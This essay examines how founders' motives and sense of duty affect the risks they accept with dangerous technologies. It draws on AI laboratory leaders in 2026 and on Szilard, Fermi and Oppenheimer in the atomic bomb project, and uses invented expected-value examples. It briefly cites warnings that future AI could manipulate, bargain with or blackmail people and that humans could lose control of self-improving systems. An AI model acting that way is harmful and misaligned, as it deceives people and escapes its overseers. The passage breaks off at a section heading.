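# How founders' motives and sense of responsibility affect the risks they take with powerful technologies

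## What the question is and the terms it needs

People who lead projects to build powerful technologies often describe their work as a duty. They say that the technology will do great good, or that somebody worse will build it first if they don't. It is not obvious whether this kind of motive makes people more careful or more willing to take risks. The question has become pressing with artificial intelligence (AI), because the leaders of the main AI companies are competing to build a technology that they publicly say could lead to catastrophe.

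Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In the prospectus it filed in October, the company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). He and six others had left a rival, OpenAI, to found a company that would put safety first. Anthropic's market value after the first day of trading was $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

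The pattern appears at more than one company. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving systems, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Several industry leaders also called for a slower pace that autumn, though all of them kept developing AI.

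A founder can believe a technology is dangerous, care about the people exposed to the danger, and still judge that building it is right. Going ahead therefore doesn't show that the founder's warnings are insincere or that the founder doesn't care. Explaining how this is possible requires a few definitions.

### Terms

A *founder* is a person who starts or leads a project and can decide whether it goes ahead. This includes scientific leaders such as Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, physicists who directed laboratories in the American atomic bomb project, although neither started a company and both answered to the government. Anthropic's founders have this power through a single share they hold collectively, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares the company issues. An Anthropic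 engineer may worry more than the founders do, but is not a founder in this sense because they cannot stop the project.

A *transformative technology project* is an attempt to build something whose success or failure would affect very many people who had no say in it. Examples include the atomic bomb, genetic engineering and advanced AI. OceanGate, the company whose submersible imploded in 2023 with its founder and four others aboard, is too small in scale to fit this definition, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, does not quite fit either. Both are still useful comparisons because investigators and courts examined their founders' decisions in detail.

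*Felt responsibility* is a person's sense that they are answerable for an outcome. *Accountability* is having to justify a decision to others who can reward, punish or overrule the person who made it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed felt responsibility at a New York luncheon in December 2025. The Cyprus Mail reports that when a questioner asked whether he felt like Oppenheimer, he said he felt the weight of responsibility. A person can sincerely feel this even if nobody can overrule them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta appealed to accountability when he argued that laboratories have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they face heavy liability for it.

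Accountability comes in degrees. Anthropic's founders answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but they can dissolve it if all seven founders agree and a majority of the voting shareholders joins them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model for more tests. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, finds a similar gap in Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, modelled on bank supervisors. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can only watch and report holds a founder accountable only to the extent that publicity harms the founder.

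*Risk acceptance* is the highest level of danger at which a person will still go ahead, whereas risk perception is how large the person thinks the danger is. Suppose two engineers agree that a test has a 1% chance of killing people nearby, but one runs it and the other refuses. They perceive the same risk but differ in how much they accept. Two other engineers would both refuse any risk above 1%, but one estimates the danger at 0.1% and the other at 5%, so only the first runs the test. Someone who saw only the four decisions could not tell these disagreements apart, though they call for different remedies. Better measurements might settle the second disagreement but not the first, because the first two engineers already agree on the size of the danger.

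Public statements often leave out how much risk is acceptable. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that companies should not accept excessive risks simply to stay ahead of competitors, as Rai recounts in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Almost anyone could agree with that, because the disagreement is about which risks are excessive.

Two Anthropic researchers made choices close to those in the example that same month. Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (research on making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed the warning while still working there and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Their choices don't show that they accepted different amounts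 of the same risk, because they could have agreed that the danger was grave and disagreed about its size. Coxon also thought neither company was acting responsibly, while Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best. They may have differed mainly over what a worried researcher achieves by leaving.

### Four places where a motive can enter

To decide whether to build a technology, a founder has to compare what would happen if they built it with what would happen if they didn't. A motive can affect how much the founder values success, how dangerous they think the technology is, how much weight they give to harm to others, and what they believe will happen if they don't build it. A change in any one of these can reverse the decision, even if the other three stay the same.

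In an invented example, a founder counts success as a gain of 100 and disaster as a loss of 5,000, all of it falling on other people. The founder thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, gives a loss to strangers the same weight as an equal gain, and believes that nobody else would build the technology. The expected value of building it is 99 (a 99% chance of gaining 100) minus 50 (a 1% chance of losing 5,000), or 49. Not building it is worth 0, so the founder builds it.

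If the value of success were 40 instead of 100, the total would fall to about minus 10 and the founder would stop. Money, fame, curiosity, the wish to be first and the hope of curing the sick can all raise this value. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that no one could have treated fifty years ago. Someone with that history may well value success highly and accept more danger to achieve it, while seeing no less danger than other people do.

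If the value stays at 100 but the estimate of danger rises from 1% to 2%, the total drops to minus 2, and again the founder stops. A motive affects the decision here by biasing this estimate, since a person who wants to build has a reason to look for evidence that building is safe. The builder also has some control over the danger itself. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI is not fixed but depends on how people build it, and that the right choices could make it very small. If so, safety work can justify a lower estimate. The same reasoning lets founders expect less danger from their own project than from anyone else's, which is the safer-builder belief. Amodei adds that he and his colleagues would stop if they ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. This condition for reversing the decision concerns the estimate of danger, though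 he attaches no figure to it.

The weight a founder gives to harm is separate from its likelihood. A founder may hold that killing people who never agreed to the risk is twice as bad as the loss of life alone. With the danger back at 1%, that takes the total to minus 1. A sense of responsibility can change how founders weigh outcomes, but it doesn't always make them more cautious. A founder who feels responsible for the people a project might kill gives more weight to harm, while one who feels responsible for patients who will die without a new treatment puts a higher value on success.

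The belief about what will happen if the founder abstains has the most drastic effect. Take the founder who thought the danger was 2%, valued building at minus 2, and decided against it. Suppose this founder now learns that a rival will build the same thing anyway, with a 4% danger. Abstaining was worth 0 but is now worth 96 less 200, or minus 104, so building is the better choice. In the original case the founder would have refused any danger above roughly 2%. Now the founder will accept any danger below the rival's, and would build at 40% if the rival stood at 41%. The value of success and the weight given to harm no longer affect the choice, because both futures contain the technology. This holds only for a founder who values success equally whoever achieves it. One who wants the credit or the money may build even when the rival is a little safer. A founder who cares only about the outcome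 should step aside if they think the rival is safer.

Amodei takes this step in his September essay, where he writes that not building "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives people of the benefits. But the arithmetic above depends on the founder's project replacing the rival's. If both build, the public bears both dangers, and the case for building needs further support. Amodei offers some in the November essay, where he argues that a careful company that succeeds can induce the others to copy its safety practices, which lowers the danger from all of them.

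Rivals make the same comparison, so a change of belief on one side can alter the whole race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, made of two competing developers. Its four inputs are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and the uncertainty over whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, restricting the laggard's supply of chips does not end this outcome, but it ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more harmful.

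### How anyone can know a founder's motives

Nobody observes a motive directly, so historians and journalists infer it from what people wrote at the time, said under oath, remembered afterwards and gave up.

Letters and emails written at the time are valuable evidence of a founder's motives because the writer did not know how things would end. But a founder writing to a recruit, a donor or a minister picks the reasons likely to persuade that person. The letters and emails that survive are also seldom a fair sample. Many company emails, for example, become public only because one side in a lawsuit found them useful.

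Witnesses who lie under oath can be punished, and lawyers can check their testimony against documents. But witnesses answer only what they are asked, often years after the event and with their money or liberty at stake. American law also makes a company liable for false statements in its prospectus, but the threat of suits rewards the company for listing every conceivable danger, so the list is poor evidence of what its founders fear. Anthropic gave 93 of 335 pages to risks, whereas SpaceX had given 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is therefore informative, but experienced readers drew opposite conclusions from the contents. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest disclosures any company had made before going public, while thezvi thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound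 like a normal business.

Memoirs and later essays give the fullest accounts of motive, but they are also the most affected by hindsight and self-justification. People who know how a story ended tend to remember having expected it. They also had several reasons at the time, and can choose in good faith the ones that now look best. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research. Part of his account can be checked, because he points to work on AI's risks from 2016, well before Anthropic existed. That work is good evidence that he was concerned about the risks then, but it cannot establish that this concern led him to start a company about five years later. It is also hard to judge the motives of people who leave. Umoh (2026) observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the longer someone takes part in something they later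 call dangerous, the harder it is to separate principled dissent from "retrospective absolution".

Choices that require founders to give something up seem to be better evidence of their motives than what they say. Karpf applies this test to Amodei, who in his view was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. In a longer piece, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine, so his test bears on how strong it is relative to other motives. But going ahead with a sale may not show that the concern is weaker, because a founder may believe that money helps a company make its technology safer. On the day of the sale, Amodei said that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record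 IPO*.

A sacrifice is also evidence only about the issue over which it was made. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal is real evidence of a principle about misuse by a customer, but it is weak evidence of how much danger the founders would accept from building the models. The founders have also said they will give 80% of their equity to philanthropy. The Los Angeles Times notes that this commitment is voluntary. Each stake is worth more than $20 billion, so the remaining fifth would still exceed $4 billion, and even giving away all of it would not rule out a wish for power or fame. Lobbying offers another check, because it shows what a company will pay to prevent. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted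 by Axios, contrasted OpenAI's public worries with its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

Each kind of evidence is more convincing when it agrees with another kind that has a different weakness. A private letter written before the event is about the strongest evidence available if the founder also made a sacrifice consistent with it on the same issue.

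Good evidence about one founder cannot show how common a pattern is. Historians return to the atomic bomb, and journalists to FTX and OceanGate, because of how those projects ended. In a hypothetical set of a hundred projects, eighty are led by people who felt a duty to build. Five projects end in disaster, four of them under leaders who felt that duty. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find a sense of duty in four cases out of five and might blame it. But the rate of disaster is one in twenty whether or not the leaders felt the duty. Finding this out requires data on the other ninety-five projects too. Famous cases can show that a motive led to a decision, and by what steps, but measuring how often it does so requires experiments and samples that researchers drew without regard to the ending. The founders of AI companies are setting down their reasons before anyone knows the outcome,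 which limits hindsight, but the public reads those reasons because these are the companies that succeeded.

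## What drives founders, and how far their stated motives can be believed

A founder may go ahead with a dangerous project to find something out, beat a rival, get rich, stay in charge or do some good. These motives can all lead to the same decision, but they differ in what would make the founder change it, and so in how much danger the founder will accept.

### Five motives

*Curiosity* is the wish to learn how something works or whether it is possible. A curious founder will probably be hard to stop while the problem is interesting, but fairly easy to persuade to hold back a product, because they value the discovery regardless of what anyone later does with it.

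*Rivalry* is the wish to come first. It should make a founder accept more danger as the nearest competitor gets closer, and less once the lead is secure. If a founder skips a safety test when a competitor is a month behind but runs the same test when the competitor is two years behind, rivalry is a likely reason.

A founder who wants wealth has good reason to avoid accidents that would ruin the company, but much less reason to avoid harming people who can't sue it or stop buying from it. Fines and lawsuits should influence this founder more than appeals to conscience.

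*Control* often conflicts with wealth. Noam Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) describes a choice between being rich and being "king". A company usually needs outside money and experienced managers to grow, and founders give up shares and board seats to get them. Founders who care most about control keep both and settle for a smaller company. With a dangerous technology, this desire for control could reduce or increase the risk. A founder who refuses investors' money may build more slowly, but may also fight any board or regulator with the power to stop the project.

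*Mission* is the wish to do good for other people, and its effect on risk depends on what that good is. A founder who hopes to cure diseases has a reason to hurry, but one who wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to stop, unless they believe that building the technology is the way to prevent it.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that differences in founders' motives affect their decisions. Emmanuelle Fauchart and Marc Gruber, in *Darwinians, Communitarians, and Missionaries* (2011), studied 49 founders of firms in the sports equipment industry and identified three types. Darwinians wanted a profitable business and measured themselves against competitors, communitarians wanted to serve a group they belonged to, and missionaries wanted to advance a cause. A founder's type shaped which customers the firm served, which needs it tried to meet and what resources it used. Some founders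 combined types.

The study used a small sample from one industry, and it examined how people set up firms, not how much danger to others they would accept. Its categories also fit AI founders imperfectly. The Darwinian type combines wealth with rivalry, and there is no separate type for curiosity or control. But the study's method of looking for founders' motives in their decisions can still be applied to AI founders.

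### "Technically sweet"

The best-known statement of curiosity as a motive comes from Oppenheimer, who said that people who come across something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. The transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002) shows that he was mainly discussing the hydrogen bomb, though writers on AI often quote the remark as being about the atomic bomb. At a hearing over his security clearance on 13 April 1954, he was explaining why he and the government's other scientific advisers had opposed an all-out hydrogen bomb programme in October 1949. He then said that it had been the same with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making.

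Three days later, Oppenheimer more specifically described the 1949 programme as "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense, and the 1951 programme as "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He therefore meant the hydrogen bomb design of early 1951, which historians call the Teller–Ulam design. In it, radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer named the physicist Edward Teller as the principal inventor.

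The advisers' objections to the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were moral and political. Oppenheimer insisted in his testimony that they had opposed it because they disliked the weapon, not because they doubted it would work. Two of them, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Yet by Oppenheimer's account, the committee never raised the moral and political objections again when it later advised on the programme, although the new design made the weapon no less destructive.

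Oppenheimer may have dropped his moral objection to the hydrogen bomb for reasons other than the beauty of the design. The government had already decided to go ahead. He also said that if the advisers had known in 1949 what he knew by 1954, they would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. A workable design makes building more attractive, but it also makes a rival more likely to succeed, and we can't tell from his testimony how much each effect mattered to him. When he testified, he was answering a charge that he had delayed the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to stress how readily he had come to support it.

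Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, later echoed the phrase. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Khatchadourian reports overhearing him tell the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

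This is more believable than most statements of motive because it doesn't flatter the speaker. It is still limited evidence about founders. Hinton was a researcher who could not have stopped the field by abstaining, and he told Bostrom that he expected no real AI before 2070, so the danger he was accepting seemed decades away. But neither he nor Oppenheimer claimed the danger was small. In both accounts, they saw the danger, and curiosity affected what they were willing to do about it.

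### Hassabis, Amodei and Altman

Two books published in 2026 describe the motives of the people who lead the main AI laboratories. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* is a biography of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and runs it as part of Google. Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* covers the race between several companies. Mallaby's and Roose's interpretations need to be distinguished from what the men themselves said, because readers can easily mistake a biographer's words for the subject's own account of his motives.

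Hassabis comes closest to being driven purely by curiosity. He told Mallaby that at his desk at two in the morning he could feel "like reality is staring at me, screaming at me", according to a review in The Wire. The grander claim that he wanted to build "an omniscient machine" is Mallaby's, quoted in the essay *Demis Hassabis and The Infinity Machine*. The philosopher John Gray, an outsider, thinks Hassabis is uninterested in money or power except as means to understanding the universe and using that knowledge for human benefit (*AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, 2026).

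On money, at least one action supports this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recounted that Hassabis's employer at a video game company offered him more than a million dollars in today's money to stay, but he left to study computer science at Cambridge. The same motive had a worse result at his first company, Elixir. He wanted such advanced technology in its games that, in Mallaby's view, he killed the company by demanding too much of the engineers. At DeepMind, the head of the team predicting the shapes of proteins said that the accuracy Hassabis wanted was impossible. Hassabis replaced him, but only after listening to the scientists' meetings to judge whether they still had ideas to try, so this was not a blind gamble. The team succeeded. Both episodes fit the prediction that a curious founder pushes on when others would settle for what they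 have. Elixir's failure, though, hurt people connected with the company and did not put the public at risk.

Hassabis has other motives too. When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation, he told Mallaby "this is war". He also told Mallaby that power does not interest him "in and of itself". The Wire's reviewers contrast this with the departure of his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They say Hassabis quietly ousted him, using a misconduct investigation as cover. Suleyman's account differs sharply from Mallaby's, so the episode is weak evidence either way. Hassabis once hoped that formal institutions would govern AI, but according to the review, he now aims to be in the room where people make the decisions. That aim doesn't show whether he wants power for its own sake, because someone who wants control only as a means to safety will often behave the same way.

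Roose traces Amodei's motives to the atomic bomb. He told CBS News, in *Kevin Roose on AI*, that Amodei's scientific hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later urged the United States to build the bomb before Germany could. Roose says the belief that the "good guys" must build AI first comes from Szilard. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a summary of Roose's views, adds that Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and has likened himself to Szilard. Both accounts report the comparison, but neither quotes Amodei making it.

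But his own words come close to it. He said in 2025 that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife" (quoted in Pillay, 2025, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). He explained that building too fast risks losing control of AI, and building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win.

That statement combines mission with rivalry, and VandeHei finds it unclear whether the reckless people Amodei wants to beat are in China or at OpenAI. If Amodei only wanted to keep authoritarian states from winning, a lead held by OpenAI would serve that aim too. His wish to be ahead of OpenAI needs some further reason, and he has both principled and personal ones. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* reports that he and his co-founders left OpenAI over safety, but also after struggles over power and credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly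 views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* gives examples from the same reporting. Amodei objected strongly to the idea that OpenAI might one day sell human-level AI to governments or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. He also tried to limit OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's influence over the company's language models, and he felt slighted when colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. A person can care about all of these at once, and probably couldn't say how much each contributed to the decision to leave.

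Altman's motives are the hardest to determine. In VandeHei's summary of Roose, Altman has a gift for selling and an unshakable belief in making AI systems ever larger, and his purpose is a mystery. Much of this portrait comes from former colleagues, many of whom fell out with him. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis but did not interview Altman, and The Wire's reviewers find that his admiration for Hassabis sometimes "tips into advocacy" while his portrait of Altman is less nuanced. Altman's motives may look murkier than Hassabis's partly because of who gave interviews.

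Mallaby had planned to raise the comparison with the atomic bomb tactfully, but found that the founders brought it up themselves. Hassabis told him proudly that DeepMind's first London office was beside the pedestrian crossing where Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis found this fitting because DeepMind was "the new Manhattan Project". Mallaby also says that Altman volunteers that he shares a birthday with Oppenheimer, though Mallaby must have heard this from someone else. Such comparisons acknowledge a danger, but they also liken the speaker to the most important scientists of the twentieth century.

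### Whether they mean it

Sceptics suspect that founders' talk of danger and duty is a sales technique. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which attracts investors and engineers, and worrying aloud about distant catastrophes may draw attention away from harms the product is causing now. There is some evidence that safety has commercial uses. Mint reports that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which Amodei has likened to tobacco companies. The strategy included Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in its chatbot.

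Sceptics can also point to what companies do. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Pillay that idealistic public statements often don't match the business logic behind decisions. She said AI teams had several times had to cut corners to launch before a competitor.

Altman's public statements have also changed in a way that could look convenient. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023, when OpenAI had a popular product to sell, he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. In his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI, the only specific downside he named was disruption to jobs. He may have stressed the danger to attract donors and later played it down to attract customers, or he may have changed his mind as he saw how the technology was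 developing. His statements alone are not enough to tell which.

The marketing theory doesn't easily explain why some technology executives, who also have products to sell, don't warn of extinction. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Google and Microsoft already had customers, though, while a new laboratory has to persuade talented people to join it rather than an established company. Still, the two companies show that a large AI business can do without warnings of extinction.

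Statements that founders made before they could profit from them are harder to explain as marketing. Altman published his 2015 warning before OpenAI existed. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes internal messages from Amodei's time at OpenAI. In them he suggested using immersive video games to calm political unrest if AI destroyed jobs on a large scale. That suggestion would not impress customers, so it is good evidence that he expected such disruption, though not especially good evidence that he respected the people affected.

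Roose calls Amodei's argument "genuine and sincere", and Mallaby says Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely", but both were writing books about these men and may have had reason to be generous. Mallaby bases his claim partly on Hassabis's religious upbringing and on a children's party where Hassabis listened politely while a publisher with no technical knowledge advised him on AI. This says little about whether Hassabis cares about safety. The journalist Karen Hao, a severe critic of the industry, has less reason to be generous. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), she describes "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley built around a concept she considers unscientific. She objects that they believe too much, which is close to the opposite of calling them cynical.

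Amodei's concern about the use of technology in war is the best-supported case of sincerity. In March 2003, ten days before the invasion of Iraq, he was a student at the California Institute of Technology and read a petition to the Pasadena City Council. In it, he and other students said they were "profoundly distressed" that the technology they created might be used indiscriminately for war. He had no commercial motive for saying so. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons is consistent with that petition, and it harmed the company. According to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach* (2026), the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously kept for businesses linked to Russia and China.

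Amodei's later sacrifice is consistent with his early statement, but two facts qualify this. His refusal proved popular, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, though he could hardly have counted on that. Claude had also already been running in American military intelligence networks for a year and a half, through the defence contractor Palantir, so his principle evidently permits a good deal of military work and rules out particular uses.

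It is hard to argue that the founders invented their fears to sell AI. But a founder can sincerely believe AI is dangerous without building it out of a sense of duty. Altman's 2015 warning shows that he thought AI was dangerous. It does not show that he decided to build it for that reason. In June of that year he said publicly that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He was presumably joking, and he did not mention a duty. Hinton, in his answer to Bostrom, had the "usual arguments" ready but said they were not his real reason. Even a founder who believes those arguments may have started out of curiosity or ambition and found the arguments afterwards.

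### Why a sincere founder can still take bad risks

A founder's sincerity does not make the technology less dangerous, nor does it lower the risk the founder will accept. When nobody else would build the technology, the highest chance of disaster a founder will accept is V/(V + L), where V is the value they put on success and L the loss they see in disaster. In the earlier invented example, V was 100 and L was 5,000, which gave a limit of about 2%. With the same L, a founder who only wants a fortune, and values it at 40, will accept up to about 0.8%. A founder who sincerely believes that the technology will end most disease, and values that at 1,000, will accept up to about 17%.

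A money-minded founder would probably not count strangers' losses in full. Counting them at a tenth raises that founder's limit to about 7%. The idealist might count them double, which lowers the idealist's limit to about 9%, still higher than the money-minded founder's. These numbers are invented, and different ones would reverse the order. So knowing that a founder is an idealist tells outsiders little about how much danger that founder will accept, unless they also know how much the founder thinks is at stake on each side.

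Idealists may also be harder to deter. A fine that exceeds the expected profit gives a founder who wants money a reason to stop, but a founder who believes that the future of humanity depends on the project would think almost any fine worth paying. Evidence of danger may not slow such a founder down either. Spider's Web remarks that Amodei treats his own high estimate of the danger as a reason to speed up. That is consistent with his belief that authoritarian states would otherwise develop the technology first, but holding this belief sincerely doesn't make it more likely to be true.

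Sincerity also does not give a founder the right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. *Demis Hassabis and The Infinity Machine* makes this objection, asking whether one person's "private appetite for knowledge should command public destiny". Hassabis has partly conceded the point. He told an interviewer in February 2025 that the people leading AI carry "a huge amount of responsibility—probably too much", and that society needs to think about what bodies should govern it.

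## Duty to build against duty not to endanger in the atomic bomb project

Like the leaders of AI companies today, the scientists of the American atomic bomb project had to decide how much danger other people should bear. They worked in secret, so they could not ask the public, and many of them feared that Nazi Germany would build the weapon first. People in that position can feel two conflicting duties. The *duty to build* is the belief that not building would be wrong because it would allow harm or forgo some good. The *duty not to endanger* is the obligation not to expose people to serious harm without their consent.

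Either the duty to build or the duty not to endanger can be the more cautious one, because caution means guarding against the worse mistake, and the scientists disagreed about which mistake was worse. Those who feared a German bomb thought it reckless to wait, while those who feared what the bomb would do in anybody's hands thought the same of hurrying.

### What "conservative" meant in 1939

A uranium nucleus can split when it absorbs a neutron, a process called fission. If it gives off more neutrons as it splits, these can split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 and thought at once that a chain reaction might be possible. He asked the Columbia University physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Rabi's colleague Enrico Fermi that they should keep the idea secret.

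Szilard described what followed in taped interviews, published after his death as *Reminiscences* (1968) and in the collection *The Intellectual Migration*. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to his office to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

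Rabi disagreed with Fermi about how to respond to the 10 per cent estimate, not about the estimate itself, so they differed over risk acceptance rather than risk perception. But the estimate was of the chance that a chain reaction would work, and much more had to happen before one could kill anyone. Fermi could have agreed with Rabi that a 10 per cent chance of dying from pneumonia was alarming and still thought it too early to worry about uranium.

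Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction to avoid a false alarm, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions against disaster. But preparing for the worst doesn't settle whether to build. In early 1939 Szilard's precaution was to keep physicists quiet, and by August it was to get the American government involved.

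People who warn about AI now retell the exchange. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, ends the story with Fermi reconsidering, but Szilard said that the difference between them on that first day lasted throughout. His account is less reliable as evidence because he gave it after Hiroshima had proved him right about chain reactions, and because his editors cite no dated letters for this conversation, although they could match several later events to such letters.

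### Szilard's move from secrecy to urging the bomb

When Szilard first thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he already saw that it might lead to an atomic bomb, according to *Leo Szilard*, an American government profile from OSTI. Physics Today reports that he feared the consequences from the start and tried to gain some control over them. He applied for a patent and involved the British Admiralty. In December 1938, having failed to find an element that would work, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later, after hearing about fission, he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal.

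Szilard's first plan was to prevent anyone in Germany from learning that a bomb was possible. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and the United States discuss the subject privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn tested whether it did at Columbia, using radium that Szilard had rented with a $2,000 loan from a friend, and they saw the neutrons. Szilard later wrote that he knew then that the world was headed for trouble.

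Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold back the results. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision. Then Joliot's group announced the same discovery in *Nature*, and Fermi thought secrecy was now pointless. Szilard argued that they should still keep silent, because they would know Joliot's results while he did not know theirs, and he would have to agree to secrecy. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decided after a few weeks to publish. By Szilard's account, Pegram's decision rested partly on a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard himself had told that physicist, under a promise of silence.

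Secrecy might have satisfied both duties, since it would have hindered a German bomb without anyone building an American one. But it required every capable laboratory to cooperate, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end it.

Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, had told the Columbia group that the matter was too serious for them to take responsibility for it, and that they had to inform the government. Fermi then spoke to a Navy committee, which did nothing. In July, Szilard calculated that a chain reaction looked promising in a mixture of uranium and graphite. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and they went to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians. Their plan to warn Belgium turned into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. It was dated 2 August, six months after Szilard had asked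 Joliot for silence. According to a history by the US Department of Energy, the letter said that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and urged the government to support the research, as Einstein believed Germany was already doing.

In February 1940, no experiments on a uranium chain reaction were under way in the United States. That month Szilard wrote a paper explaining how to produce such a reaction with graphite. He proposed to tell the government that he would publish it unless officials asked him not to and were willing to act. He may have been bluffing, since he also asked the journal to delay publication. Still, he was now threatening to reveal the kind of information he had tried hard to hide. The threat makes sense if he thought American inaction had become more dangerous than disclosure, but it shows how far the duty to build had displaced his earlier aim of secrecy.

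Szilard and his friends had very little authority when they made these choices, though they looked for people who had some. Two of the people they approached were careful with money because they had to justify their spending to others, but in Szilard's telling, neither asked whether the work might hurt anyone. The research director of a company that made graphite told Szilard that he was a gambling man himself, but that Szilard was asking him to gamble with "the stockholders' money". In June 1940 the chairman of the government's uranium committee dissolved a group of scientific advisers that included Szilard and Fermi. He feared that Congress would investigate if the government spent perhaps half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants and the chain reaction then failed.

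### Compton's reactor in Chicago

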